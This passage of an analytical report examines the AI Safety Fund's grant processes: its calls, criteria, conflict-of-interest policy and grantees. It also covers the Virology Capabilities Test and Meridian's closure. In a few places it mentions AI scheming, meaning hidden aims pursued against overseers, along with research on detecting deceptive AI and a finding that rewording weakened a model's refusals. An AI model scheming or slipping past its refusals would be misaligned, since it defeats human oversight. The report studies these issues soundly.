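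- Nineteen compared research topics by type of sponsor. They showed that industry tends to favor work on products, processes or activities that it can commercialize.
- Seven analyzed internal company documents and described how industries had reshaped whole fields by favoring topics that supported their legal and policy positions.
- Ten used surveys or interviews. The researchers who took part generally knew that sponsorship could affect their priorities.

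In a separate study by Fabbri's group, 40% of the research projects that the food industry sponsored dealt with lack of physical activity and 10% with highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Exercise does affect health, so all of those projects could have been honest and useful. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), a paper led by the biologist Joseph Bak-Coleman, argues that companies can distort a field just by supporting earnest researchers whose work happens to suit them.

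The evidence is mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that some analyses found no significant skew in academic agendas from commercial links, and that studies on both sides relied on surveys, interviews or case studies. The review by Fabbri and colleagues maps the available studies but does not estimate how much difference a sponsor makes.

The review of industry-sponsored research applies only in part to the AI Safety Fund. The industries it covered included tobacco, pharmaceuticals, food, mining, chemicals and alcohol, as Medical Xpress (2018) reported. AI companies can't sell a biosecurity benchmark the way a drug company sells a drug, though they can use one to satisfy their own frameworks. The review's main results also don't distinguish sponsors who choose researchers themselves from sponsors who pay an outside administrator. Its general warning that sponsorship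 can change which questions researchers ask still applies.

Research on social media offers closer evidence. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, collaboration or employment. When the papers were grouped into five subjects, three had roughly the expected share of industry ties. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and sparse in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

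The pattern is fairly similar in the fund's calls, which also give more attention to misuse by outsiders than to the companies' own conduct. The sample includes two of the fund's company donors. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues couldn't tell whether industry ties had changed scientists' interests or companies had sought out scientists whose interests already suited them. Most of the ties they counted were also direct, such as co-authorship with company staff, which is a much closer tie than a grant from Meridian.

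In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the output of five AI companies, including all four of the fund's company donors, with that of six American universities. They drew on 9,439 papers on generative AI and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on model alignment and on testing and evaluation. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas of actual use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The study's funders included the McGovern Foundation, which also gave to the AI Safety Fund.

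This matches the fund's scope rather well, but it is evidence of what companies study in-house, not of how their grants affect other people's research. The universities' figure was also only 6%. If academics neglect these subjects nearly as much as companies do, an administrator with no company donors might have written quite similar calls.

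## Inviting, reviewing and contracting grantees

The AI Safety Fund chose grantees for its first round by invitation and for its second by open competition. When the Frontier Model Forum reported the first grants in April 2024, it didn't explain who had suggested the grantees, whether anyone outside Meridian had judged their plans, or how many other researchers Meridian had considered. The open round is better documented because Meridian had to publish its dates, budget limits and criteria to attract applications.

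### Invitation and open competition

Inviting grantees is quick. The Forum announced the first grants six months after the fund's launch. The open round took about a year from the calls to the grants, though Meridian's closure partway through presumably caused some of the delay. An administrator can also invite people whose earlier work is known to be good, or ask a particular team for a test that nobody has proposed.

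Invitation also spares researchers a lot of wasted effort. If each of the roughly 90 unsuccessful proposals in the open round took two weeks to write, applicants spent about three and a half years on them in total.

However, an administrator can only invite people it has heard of. Meridian was new to AI, so it probably got many candidates' names from others, and researchers at the donor companies were obvious people to ask. Those researchers could have favored people close to the companies without intending to, because people recommend former colleagues and authors whose papers they have read, and a company researcher's former colleagues often work at AI companies or with them. This kind of favoritism is hard to detect because researchers who aren't invited don't know they were overlooked.

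An open competition lets the administrator choose from more teams, including some that none of its advisers know, and makes it compare them. Favoritism is still possible, because the administrator could write a topic with one team in mind or tell a few people about a call weeks before it opens. Reviewers may also favor applicants whose names they recognize. Meridian Prime asked applicants for their degrees, publications and earlier projects, so whoever assessed those qualifications must have known who the applicants were.

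An invitation can also help a grantee in a later competition. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said the fund had supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had completed earlier that year. The money almost certainly came from the invited round, because the second-round grants were still months away. SecureBio then won a second-round grant as well. It may well have deserved both grants, but by then it had already finished a project for the fund, which most of its competitors couldn't have done.

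Meridian had one way to find researchers without relying on the donors' contacts, an online form that asked for views on the research agenda and let researchers ask how to take part. The Forum's earlier fund page directed people interested in future rounds to this form. But the form appeared in the same notice as the first grants, too late to help with that round.

Starting with a small invited round was reasonable for a new fund that wanted to get some research going. Meridian could still have published a paragraph on how it found the grantees.

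### Applying in the open round

Applicants had nine weeks to prepare a proposal for the biosecurity and cybersecurity grants, and six and a half weeks, including the Christmas holidays, for the agents call.

| | Biosecurity and cybersecurity | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Opening date | 18 November 2024 | 16 December 2024 |
| Questions | Due by 25 November, with answers on 9 December | Through an online form, with no stated deadline |
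| Closing date | 20 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 |
| Maximum budget | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Maximum duration | One year | One year |

Meridian allowed only a week for questions on the November calls. Researchers at UC Santa Cruz who relied on their university for news missed the question period, because the university sent its notice in early December (UCSC, 2024). The university also wanted an intake form before its internal deadline. However, Meridian posted its answers for everyone, which was fair because nobody could gain an advantage from a private conversation with its staff.

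For the agents call, Meridian Prime referred applicants to the general answers from the earlier calls and warned that replies to new questions might be slow over the holidays. An applicant who already knew someone at Meridian might have gotten answers faster.

The budget limits probably affected universities more than small nonprofits. Universities usually charge for overheads, and Meridian didn't specify in the calls how much of that charge it would pay. If a university adds 50% to direct costs, a $600,000 budget leaves $400,000 for research. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* limits overheads to 10% of direct research costs, which would leave about $545,000 of the same budget.

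The one-year limit favored teams that already had staff. A university group planning an uplift study would typically need an ethics board's approval before recruiting participants, and might also have to hire a researcher. An automated benchmark is much easier to finish in a year. Meridian asked for uplift studies in both November calls, so it evidently thought some teams could finish them in time.

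Meridian gave no date for its decisions, and AI Safety Fund applicants waited about ten months for their grants. A university can usually wait that long, but an independent researcher may have taken another job by then. The Foresight Institute, by comparison, aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline. It tells applicants that strong proposals go to technical advisers and may lead to written questions or a short call.

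In all three calls, Meridian offered to share particularly strong applications with "other philanthropists" if the applicant agreed. This gave good projects a second chance at funding, and Meridian was right to ask permission, since proposals contain unpublished plans. But it didn't name the other funders or rule out AI companies. Before agreeing, a researcher who planned to test a company's model might have wanted to know whether that company could see the proposal.

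### Eight criteria without weights

Meridian used the same eight criteria in all three calls, with small changes for each field:

- Impact: how useful the results would be, and whether anyone could put them into practice
- Feasibility: a clear timeline with milestones, and a plan for likely problems
- Relevance: direct application to frontier models, and knowledge of existing research
- Peer review: a plan for getting feedback from other researchers and using it
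- Technical qualifications: the team's record in AI safety and the field concerned
- Ethics: safety protocols, secure handling of sensitive data, and honesty towards collaborators
- Equity: a contribution to diversity in the research community, particularly for underserved populations
- Accessibility: open-source release, or a good reason to limit access

"Peer review" here means the feedback that applicants planned to get on their own research, not other scientists' review of the proposals.

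Meridian applied the ethics criterion to biosecurity research by warning applicants not to mislead contract research organizations or cloud laboratories (labs that run experiments ordered online) without their informed consent. Otherwise, a researcher testing whether AI could help someone get a dangerous order past such a lab might have tried it on a real one.

Several of these criteria could favor the companies without anyone intending it, though they are sensible and most research funders use similar ones. The impact criterion included the "potential for implementation in real-world settings", and only a model's developer can implement many safety measures. A reviewer could in good faith give a project a low score because the companies would probably ignore its results.

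People often build a technical record in AI safety by working for AI companies or with their funding. Meridian would consider applicants without such a record if their project was especially promising and well defined, and suggested that they name advisers with relevant expertise. The calls did not bar company employees from serving as those advisers.

Meridian didn't publish how much each criterion counted. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that reviewers score two cybersecurity proposals from 1 to 5 on each criterion:

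- A benchmark that anyone can download gets 3 for impact and 5 for accessibility.
- An uplift study that will withhold some of its results for security reasons gets 5 for impact and 2 for accessibility.
- Each proposal gets a total of 23 on the other six criteria.

Only one of them can have the money.

| Invented weighting | Benchmark | Uplift study | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria equal | 31 | 30 | Benchmark |
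| Impact counts double | 34 | 35 | Uplift study |
| Accessibility counts double | 36 | 32 | Benchmark |
| Accessibility counts half | 28.5 | 29 | Uplift study |

The uplift study scores two points higher on impact and three points lower on accessibility, so it ranks higher overall if impact has more than one and a half times the weight of accessibility. Reasonable people could disagree about whether impact should count for that much.

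Someone who sets the weights after reading the proposals can choose the winner without changing any scores. Fixing the weights beforehand prevents this, and publishing them lets applicants check that they weren't changed. Meridian may have fixed its weights privately, or not used numbers at all. Many funders have reviewers discuss the proposals and form an overall judgment. This can work well, but it gives outsiders even less to check.

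### The grant evaluators

Meridian didn't name the "grant evaluators" who applied these criteria, or say where they worked or how many there were. The leftover heading from the May 2024 draft appears in both November calls but not in the December call on agents, so somebody at Meridian presumably noticed the mistake. The heading doesn't show whether Meridian approved the draft, or whether the technical reviewers described in the draft were the "grant evaluators".

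Meridian would have needed thirty reviewers if three people read each of 100 proposals and each person read ten. Together, the reviewers would have needed to know about biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. Finding thirty qualified people without ties to Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI would have been hard, so Meridian may have used fewer reviewers, had only one person read the weaker proposals, or accepted some people with company ties.

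UKRI, a public funder in Britain, invited anyone interested in reviewing applications for its *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* to complete a survey, and gave the dates on which reviewers had to be available. This doesn't guarantee independence, because company employees can also answer a public survey, but it brings in people whom the funder's existing contacts wouldn't have suggested.

Meridian doesn't seem to have explained whether its evaluators made the final choice of grantees or only advised whoever did. Funders themselves can be confused about this. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, SFC, a related grantmaker, at first said its panel of outside organizations could approve or veto grants. SFC later explained that the panel's opinions weren't binding and blamed the error on internal confusion.

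The Forum took over the fund after applications for the open round closed and before the grants were made. Even if Meridian's evaluators were completely independent, someone at the Forum could have changed their ranking. Nothing public suggests that this happened.

### The promise of independence

In all three calls, Meridian promised critics that their views would not "preclude" an award and stated that the fund "is independent of its funders".

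The promise to critics was worth making because a researcher who had publicly attacked OpenAI might otherwise have assumed that applying was pointless. It also gave Meridian's staff something to cite if a donor complained about a grantee.

By using the word "preclude", Meridian promised that criticism wouldn't rule a proposal out, but not that it wouldn't count against one. A reviewer who disliked a critic could take a point off for feasibility and another for impact, and the critic would never find out why the proposal failed. The promise also concerns the applicant's views, while a company probably has more reason to worry about the research results. A good experiment by a researcher with no opinion of Google could do far more damage to its reputation than a vague proposal from a hostile researcher.

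"Independent of its funders" is harder to assess because Meridian didn't define it. It could have meant that the donors had no vote on grants, that they never saw the proposals, or only that Meridian was a separate organization. It would have been more useful to promise that no employee of a donor company would see a proposal, score it or learn the applicant's name before the award, because everyone would then have known what counted as breaking the promise.

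### The conflict of interest policy

To be eligible, applicants had to meet the fund's conflict of interest policy, read a template of the grant agreement and confirm that they could sign it. Meridian linked to both documents on the fund's website, but neither could be opened there, so their terms can't be assessed.

The calls do show that the policy applied to applicants. It may have barred employees of the donor companies, relatives of Meridian's staff, or people with some other connection to the fund, and it may also have covered reviewers. The policy was particularly important when applicants were for-profit businesses, which Meridian accepted if they were "mission-driven", a term it didn't define. A startup that sells safety testing to AI developers could plausibly qualify. Its best customers might be the fund's donors, which would give it an obvious reason to test their models leniently.

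Other funders have taken different approaches to conflicts of interest. The *Draft of a COI policy for the Long Term Future Fund* is based on the expectation that many grants will go to people the fund already has a relationship with. It therefore relies mostly on disclosure, and relatively few conflicts prevent a grant or require a fund member to withdraw completely. This suits a small field where many people know each other, but it works only if the fund publishes the conflicts.

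J-PAL, the research network that runs the Science for Progress Initiative, has a more formal procedure. Everyone taking part in a review, including outside peer reviewers, gets a copy of its conflict-of-interest policy beforehand. If the co-chairs suspect that someone has hidden a conflict, they ask for an explanation and investigate. If they conclude that the person did, they inform J-PAL's executive committee and take action.

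Either approach would have helped the AI Safety Fund, but neither quite fits it. Conflict policies usually focus on a reviewer's relationship with an applicant. In a fund with company donors, the ties between the reviewer's employer and the model the applicant wants to test matter at least as much. A Google employee who has never met the applicant may still have a reason to dislike a proposal to test Gemini, Google's family of models.

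The same employee might be biased in favor of a harsh test of a Microsoft product. Having reviewers withdraw only from proposals about their own employer wouldn't solve this. A better rule would bar employees of all the donor companies from scoring any proposal that names a particular company's model.

### The grant agreement

Meridian asked applicants to accept the agreement's terms before it had read their proposals. This avoids months of argument with university lawyers after the award. It also tends to give every grantee the same contract, which makes it harder for a funder to quietly add a restriction for an awkward project. But a researcher who objected to a clause had little room to negotiate, and a university that insisted on changes might have had to drop out.

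According to its file name, the template is the final agreement for the fund's second round, so the invited grantees may have signed a different version.

Publication terms are among the terms that matter most for independence. The Forum promised in its April 2024 notice that the results of funded research would be publicly available on the fund's website. Meridian's accessibility criterion also favored open release. Together, these suggest that grantees could normally publish, though neither gave them a contractual right to do so.

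Research sponsors often ask to review a paper some weeks before publication to check for confidential information. Prior review has a stronger justification for studies of dangerous capabilities, because a researcher who finds that a model helps people acquire a pathogen should tell its developer before making the finding public. Meridian required every proposal to include a plan for handling security-sensitive findings, especially unexpected ones.

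Advance notice is a problem if the developer can use it to delay a paper indefinitely or demand changes to the conclusions. A fair clause would set a fixed review period, limit the developer's comments to security and factual errors, and leave the final decision to the researcher. It would also need someone other than the developer to settle disputes about what is too dangerous to publish. It is unknown whether the fund's agreement contained similar terms.

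Intellectual property is probably the least worrying of the three. If a grantee releases a benchmark under an open-source license, the donor companies can use it for free, but so can competitors, governments and critics. An exclusive license for the donors would be much worse, since it could turn the grant into cheap contract research. Meridian's preference for open licensing makes such a clause unlikely.

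Funders can publish contracts like this. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, has published the standard grant agreement for the projects it funds under the Alignment Project, though it warns that other funders in the Alignment Project coalition may use different terms. Similarly, if the Forum issued its own contracts after taking over the AI Safety Fund, grantees may have signed a different agreement from the one applicants accepted in January 2025.

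### Names, employers, recusals and scores

To judge the open round properly, a reader would need four things that neither Meridian nor the Forum seems to have published.

The first things to disclose are the reviewers' names and employers, because without them outsiders can't tell whether company staff took part. Employers at the time of review don't reveal every conflict of interest, since a professor may have a large grant from Google or be about to join Anthropic. Reviewers often prefer anonymity so that rejected applicants can't pester them. A funder can address this by publishing a single list after the round that doesn't show who read which proposal.

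A record of recusals would show whether the conflict policy had any effect. If thirty reviewers from such a small field read 100 proposals and none recused themselves, the policy was probably very lax or they weren't following it.

Scores would reveal the most, particularly those of proposals that narrowly failed. In the invented example above, the benchmark wins by one point when all the criteria count equally. If each total were the average of three reviewers' scores, and two of them gave the benchmark two points less for feasibility, its total would drop by 1.33 and the uplift study would win. Someone who saw only the list of winners couldn't detect that. With the individual scores, an auditor could check whether reviewers with company ties were unusually hard on proposals to test their employers' models, although one round of 100 proposals would reveal only a fairly large bias.

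The scores would also show whether the final awards followed the reviewers' ranking. There can be good reasons to depart from it, such as to avoid funding two nearly identical benchmarks, but whoever did so should have recorded why.

Unsuccessful applicants have a right to privacy, and a list of rejected biosecurity proposals might give someone ideas for causing harm. SFC shares the number of positive and negative opinions on a proposed grant with the people who recommend grants, but only its staff and funders can see what each organization wrote. The AI Safety Fund would have to exclude its funders from this access, because otherwise the companies could see who had supported a study they disliked. An outside auditor could read the full file and publish a short account of it, with the unsuccessful applicants' names removed.

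## Checking who was funded and for what

The AI Safety Fund awarded about $9.2 million through 23 grants in its first two rounds. Outsiders can't see how reviewers scored the proposals, but they can check some of the results because the Frontier Model Forum has published the names and project titles of the second round's winners. It has published much less about the first round, and it seems to have disclosed only the total amount awarded in each.

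### Twelve invited recipients

In the first round, 12 invited recipients shared $4 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report. That is an average of about $333,000 each. The recipients worked on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behavior by AI.

In an April 2024 notice, the Frontier Model Forum promised that the fund's website would name the recipients in July. The list apparently came out in November, the date the Forum gives for an update on the fund's grantmaking. In a later Forum announcement, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum*, the link to the "initial cohort" leads to this update.

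The four-month delay was not terrible, but the list came out in the same month that Meridian opened the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls. If it had come out in July, before Meridian settled the topics and criteria for the next round, researchers could have asked then how Meridian found these 12 recipients.

On its own pages, the Forum names only two organizations that almost certainly received first-round grants: SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Nemesys Insights, a company that studies security threats and built a benchmark on bacterial weapons. Both had finished their work by June 2025, months before the second-round grants.

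The individual sums are harder to find. Meridian Prime reported no grant payments on its tax return for the year to September 2024. If it paid the grants the following year, that year's return is the most likely public source, because US charities normally have to list each domestic organization to which they gave more than $5,000.

The invited recipients got 12 of the 23 grants and about 43% of the money. A success rate would be meaningless for this round because there was no open competition.

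### Eleven winners from over 100 proposals

The second round is easier to check. The Frontier Model Forum named the 11 grantees on 11 December 2025, within weeks of making the awards. They were chosen from over 100 proposals, so fewer than 11% were funded. The annual report gives the total as more than $5.2 million, or about $473,000 per grantee, which is 42% above the first-round average.

This success rate is not unusual. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many AI safety researchers, accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%) in 11 months, according to its payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the Alignment Project chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, a success rate of under 7.5%.

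Zhang and colleagues also give a rate of 23.7%, which excludes applications that the fund rejected at the first screening. The Forum reported about 100 "competitive proposals", and it's unclear whether that count includes applications that failed an initial check. If it doesn't, the real success rate was lower.

The average grant was close to what Meridian had planned. For biosecurity and cybersecurity, Meridian aimed to fund eight to ten projects at $350,000 to $600,000 each, a range with a midpoint of $475,000. The budget limits make it difficult to favor a grantee with a larger award. If the two repeat grantees, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had each received $600,000, the other nine would still have averaged about $444,000.

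The Forum didn't state which project answered which call. The matches in the table below are inferred from the project titles, and three of the 11 are doubtful.

| Grantee | Subject of the project | Likely call |
|---|---|---|
| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect protein-mimetic biological threats | Biosecurity |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks | Biosecurity |
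| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Biosecurity |
| SecureBio | Evaluations of AI agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Biosecurity, possibly AI agents |
| Morgan State University | Comparison of people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI | Cybersecurity |
| Nemesys Insights | ICS benchmark and uplift study | Cybersecurity |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of AI agents that operate computers | Cybersecurity, possibly AI agents |
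| Apollo Research | Black-box monitors for scheming by AI agents | AI agents |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | AI agents |
| University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of AI agents | AI agents |
| FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in large language models | Unclear |

"ICS" most likely stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment in places such as power plants. Scheming means an AI system pursues aims it hides from the people in charge of it. A black-box monitor checks what the agent writes and does for signs of scheming, without examining the model's internals.

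FAR.AI's project may be about how well a model's safeguards hold up against a determined attacker, which would fit more than one call. It could also fall outside the example topics, since Meridian had invited such projects.

On this sorting, seven projects belong to biosecurity and cybersecurity, one fewer than the minimum Meridian planned. The real number could be from five to eight. Perhaps there were too few good proposals in those fields, or the proposals on agents were better than expected.

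None of the 11 titles plainly concerns synthetic content, although the Forum's annual report lists it among the risks that the second-round grants help to address. One of the projects may include some work on it. If none does, the Forum has described the topics of the calls as if they were the topics of the grants.

The lack of an obvious synthetic media project is slightly awkward because researchers on that topic might have broken a labeling standard that three of the company donors support. But there were 15 topics and only 11 grants, so some topics had to go without. Four others also have no obvious project: pathogen acquisition, unlearning, forecasting and agent governance infrastructure.

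The two cohorts may not cover everything the Forum has funded. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of SecureBio's year by two of the nonprofit's directors, reports "multiple grants" from the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the Frontier Model Forum. The grants supported research into AI agents, work on operational security and follow-on research from earlier pilots. SecureBio appears only once in the second cohort.

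The other grants may have come directly from the Forum, which also funds research outside the AI Safety Fund. In the annual report, the Forum's executive director wrote that it had allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the fund, about $0.8 million more than the two rounds' total. Extra grants could explain the difference, but so could administrative costs or loose rounding. A full list of grants, with their amounts and funding accounts, would show where the other grants came from and whether extra grants explain the difference.

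### Grantees with ties to the companies

At least two of the 12 first-round recipients, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, won again in the open competition. The number of first-round recipients that applied isn't public. If all 12 did, their success rate would be 17%, compared with about 10% for other applicants (nine of roughly 88), a difference that chance could easily produce. If only those two did, their success rate would be 100%, which would be harder to attribute to chance.

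SecureBio has the clearest commercial ties. Mueller and Donoughe report that in 2025 it licensed its evaluations to several frontier AI developers and worked with them on projects, including assessments of models before release. It also delivered training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which developers used to decide what to remove from their training data.

Mueller and Donoughe don't name the customers for these projects, but at least two of the fund's donors have worked with SecureBio. OpenAI gave SecureBio a week's access to GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, according to SecureBio's own account of the tests. Anthropic worked with SecureBio on evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, an entry in an online digest of Anthropic's report on that model.

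Nemesys Insights has worked for Amazon, a Forum member that didn't pay into the fund. Amazon's report *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how Nemesys assessed the model for biological risks. Nemesys gave the model 120 prompts and had three experts score the answers. Nova Premier answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that experts thought it definitely should have refused.

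Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was necessary, but not sufficient, for crossing Amazon's threshold for critical biological risk. Amazon, the client, published this unflattering result. One case can't show that such work is always candid, and a client has less reason to publish a report that would stop a release.

FutureHouse has a weaker connection. A bibliography entry on Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests that FutureHouse created, among Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic could have used the published tests without paying FutureHouse or even contacting it.

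Several other grantees, such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI, received money for work that AI developers might also want to buy. A full check would require the clients and donors of every grantee in both rounds, with dates. The dates matter because a contract that began after the grant couldn't have influenced the award unless the parties already expected it.

The projects give some evidence that the companies did not interfere to keep out unwelcome research. Seven of the 11 could produce results that embarrass a company donor: those of Faculty AI, FAR.AI, FutureHouse, Morgan State, Nemesys, SecureBio and the University of Illinois. For example, Morgan State might find that a donor's model makes inexperienced people much better at cyberattacks.

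However, no title names a company or product, and none of the projects appears to examine how a company behaves. When a danger test applies to every leading model, the developers share any embarrassment. The test may even help a developer that reports a high score, because it can present its safeguards as a response to the danger.

Whether a project embarrasses anyone also depends on which models the researchers test and whether they name them. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nemesys Insights piloted its bacterial benchmark on a single model. The researchers chose an open-source one because it was cheaper to test and attackers could easily get hold of it. They withheld its name because publicizing its performance could itself be hazardous.

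These are good reasons. But the pilot, published about half a year after the Forum announced the finished benchmark, doesn't show how dangerous any particular company's model is. The benchmark could show this later if others use it and publish the results.

### A field with few qualified teams

In AI safety testing, good researchers are probably more likely than others to have company ties, so such ties among the winners aren't suspicious in themselves. A team that can write a hard virology test is useful both to a grantmaker and to a developer that wants to know whether its model is safe to release. It can win a grant and a contract without either one causing the other.

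An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals come from teams that already work with AI companies, and these teams tend to have more experience. Impartial reviewers find 10 of those 20 proposals good enough to fund, and 12 of the other 80. If they pick 11 winners at random from these 22, an average of five will have company ties. Teams with company ties would then make up 20% of applicants but about 45% of winners, without any favoritism.

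Suppose the reviewers prefer teams with company ties when choosing between two good proposals, and ten of the 11 winners therefore have such ties. An outsider who knew only the winners might guess that ten was too many, but couldn't be sure, because nearly all the good proposals may have come from those teams. If only six or seven winners had ties, the outsider couldn't tell whether the reviewers had favored them.

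Earlier help from the companies can also give a team the experience that makes it look qualified. A developer decides who gets to test its unreleased models, and those testers learn things that other researchers can't. Reviewers who reward that experience are behaving fairly, but they pass on an advantage that came from a donor. This seems a more realistic worry than an executive asking Meridian to fund a friend.

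A list of rejected proposals would show how many applicants had company ties and how many first-round recipients had applied. It would also show whether anyone had proposed work on synthetic media or a test of one donor's product by name. If several people had and all were rejected, the fund would need to explain why.

Outsiders could also follow the rejected projects. If some later got funding elsewhere and turned out well, the reviewers may have made mistakes, and it would be worth checking whether those mistakes tended to favor the companies. Any panel rejects a few good projects, so one or two examples would not be enough to show a pattern.

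The list wouldn't be enough to prove bias, because it wouldn't measure quality and would leave out researchers who never applied. But the Forum could publish a useful part of it without naming anybody, by giving the number of proposals for each call, the number that failed the first screening, and the number from applicants with money from a donor company. The Long-Term Future Fund does something similar. Zhang and colleagues give the numbers of applications and rejections, and their table includes the grants of 25 recipients who asked for anonymity.

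### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known result of an AI Safety Fund grant. SecureBio led the work and published the test in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with pictures. SecureBio wrote it with the help of 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. It was meant to measure the know-how that people usually pick up by working in a lab and can't easily find online. The questions cover methods that could be used in medicine or misused, but SecureBio left out openly hazardous material.

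Guessing doesn't help much, because in SecureBio's tests of this type a model must select every correct option and no wrong ones. If a question had five options and one or more could be correct, there would be 31 possible answers, and a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

This helps explain why even experts score low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert average of 21.1% on the questions without images, the part of the test on which Beam's developers ran their model. It lists 279 questions for the whole test instead of 322, so the developers may have used a different version.

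When the test came out, several AI models already did better than most of the virologists in the virologists' own specialties. Scores have risen since:

- Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, scored 48%, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks such results.
- GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, scored 52.0% in SecureBio's tests before its release. It was the second model to beat every expert who had taken the test, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.
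- GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert but still got nearly half the questions wrong, so the test can still measure further progress. Comparisons with experts have become less informative, because a model that already outscores all of them can't rank any higher. These comparisons were also never exact, because SecureBio often gives its experts only some of the questions.

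The Beam report describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish, so a high score doesn't mean that a novice with a chatbot could make a virus. Mueller and Donoughe also regard the connection between benchmark scores and real-world risk as an open question. The Forum's uplift study with Sentinel Bio addresses this question more directly.

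Some of the fund's company donors use the test. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's evaluations in model cards (the reports that accompany new models) or in risk frameworks. That list covers all of the fund's four company donors except Microsoft. According to TakeOverBench, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 describes the virology test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

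Tests of this kind contributed to at least one decision to restrict a donor's product further. The bibliography entry on Anthropic's system card lists a multimodal virology evaluation among about ten biological tests and trials of Claude Opus 4. Based on all of them, Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need a stricter level of protection, and it released the model with those safeguards. It is unclear how much the virology evaluation affected that decision.

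The grant therefore produced a test that the donors wanted and would otherwise have had to build or buy, which gives some support to the worry that the fund's topics suited the companies. But the test also benefits the public and developers that gave the fund nothing, such as xAI. SecureBio publishes its scores on a dashboard that covers models from nine companies over more than three years, so anyone can compare the donors' models without relying on the donors' own reports.

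The dataset's questions are not public. The Frontier Model Forum made the dataset available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, although it had promised in 2024 that the results of funded research would appear on the fund's website. Restricting the questions is sensible, since models might otherwise learn the answers in training. But somebody has to decide who counts as an academic researcher, and a critic of the companies would want to know who that is.

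The AI Safety Fund wasn't the only funder of research on the test. In March 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for a study of how well a group of experts does on it when they work together (Open Philanthropy, *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). The size of the AI Safety Fund's contribution isn't public, so outsiders can't judge whether the test was good value.

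The fund paid for SecureBio's test, and SecureBio now earns money by licensing evaluations to developers whose models it assesses. If it reports unfavorably on a model, it could lose a customer or its early access to the next model. Neither Meridian nor any other administrator could have prevented this problem, however independently it chose SecureBio, because the problem comes from SecureBio's later work for the companies.

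SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 is reassuring on this point because it includes unfavorable findings about a product of OpenAI, which had helped pay for SecureBio's best-known test and controlled SecureBio's access to the model. SecureBio found that the model generally refused dangerous requests, but that changes in wording could weaken the refusals. It also concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical biosecurity concern.

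## Transferring the fund when the administrator closed

The AI Safety Fund lost its outside administrator because Meridian ran out of money, and nothing suggests a dispute with the donors. On 12 May 2025, Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would lay off most of its staff and finish winding down by the end of September. It blamed a shrinking pipeline of projects and the funding climate for US nonprofits. The Forum dates the announcement to June 2025, perhaps referring to a later notice about the fund itself.

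The fund had received more than 100 proposals by the end of January, and the applicants were presumably still waiting for an answer. The Forum, which the companies govern, took over the unfinished round.

### How Meridian failed

The institute had very little in reserve. At the end of September 2024, it had $20.7 million in assets and $18.1 million in liabilities, according to Impala, and its cash had fallen by 23% in a year. The gap between assets and liabilities, about $2.7 million, was less than one month of its $38 million annual revenue. Its lobbying affiliate, the Meridian Implementation Fund, also blamed a loss of federal funding in its final tax return.

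The institute couldn't use the AI Safety Fund's money to stay open. Meridian Prime, a separate legal entity, held that money. It had $13.2 million in assets, according to Holdings' database entry *Meridian Prime Inc*, and donors had restricted most of it. This arrangement presumably protected the grants from the institute's creditors.

The arrangement with Meridian Prime didn't protect the fund's ability to make grants. Meridian Prime paid no salaries of its own, so when the institute laid off its staff, the fund probably lost the people who ran it. When donors restrict nearly all their money to grants, a program can be well funded but have no staff to run it. Meridian's leaders called the closure a "wake-up call" for foundations, and their notice described unrestricted funding as a possible lifeline.

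### From Meridian to the Forum

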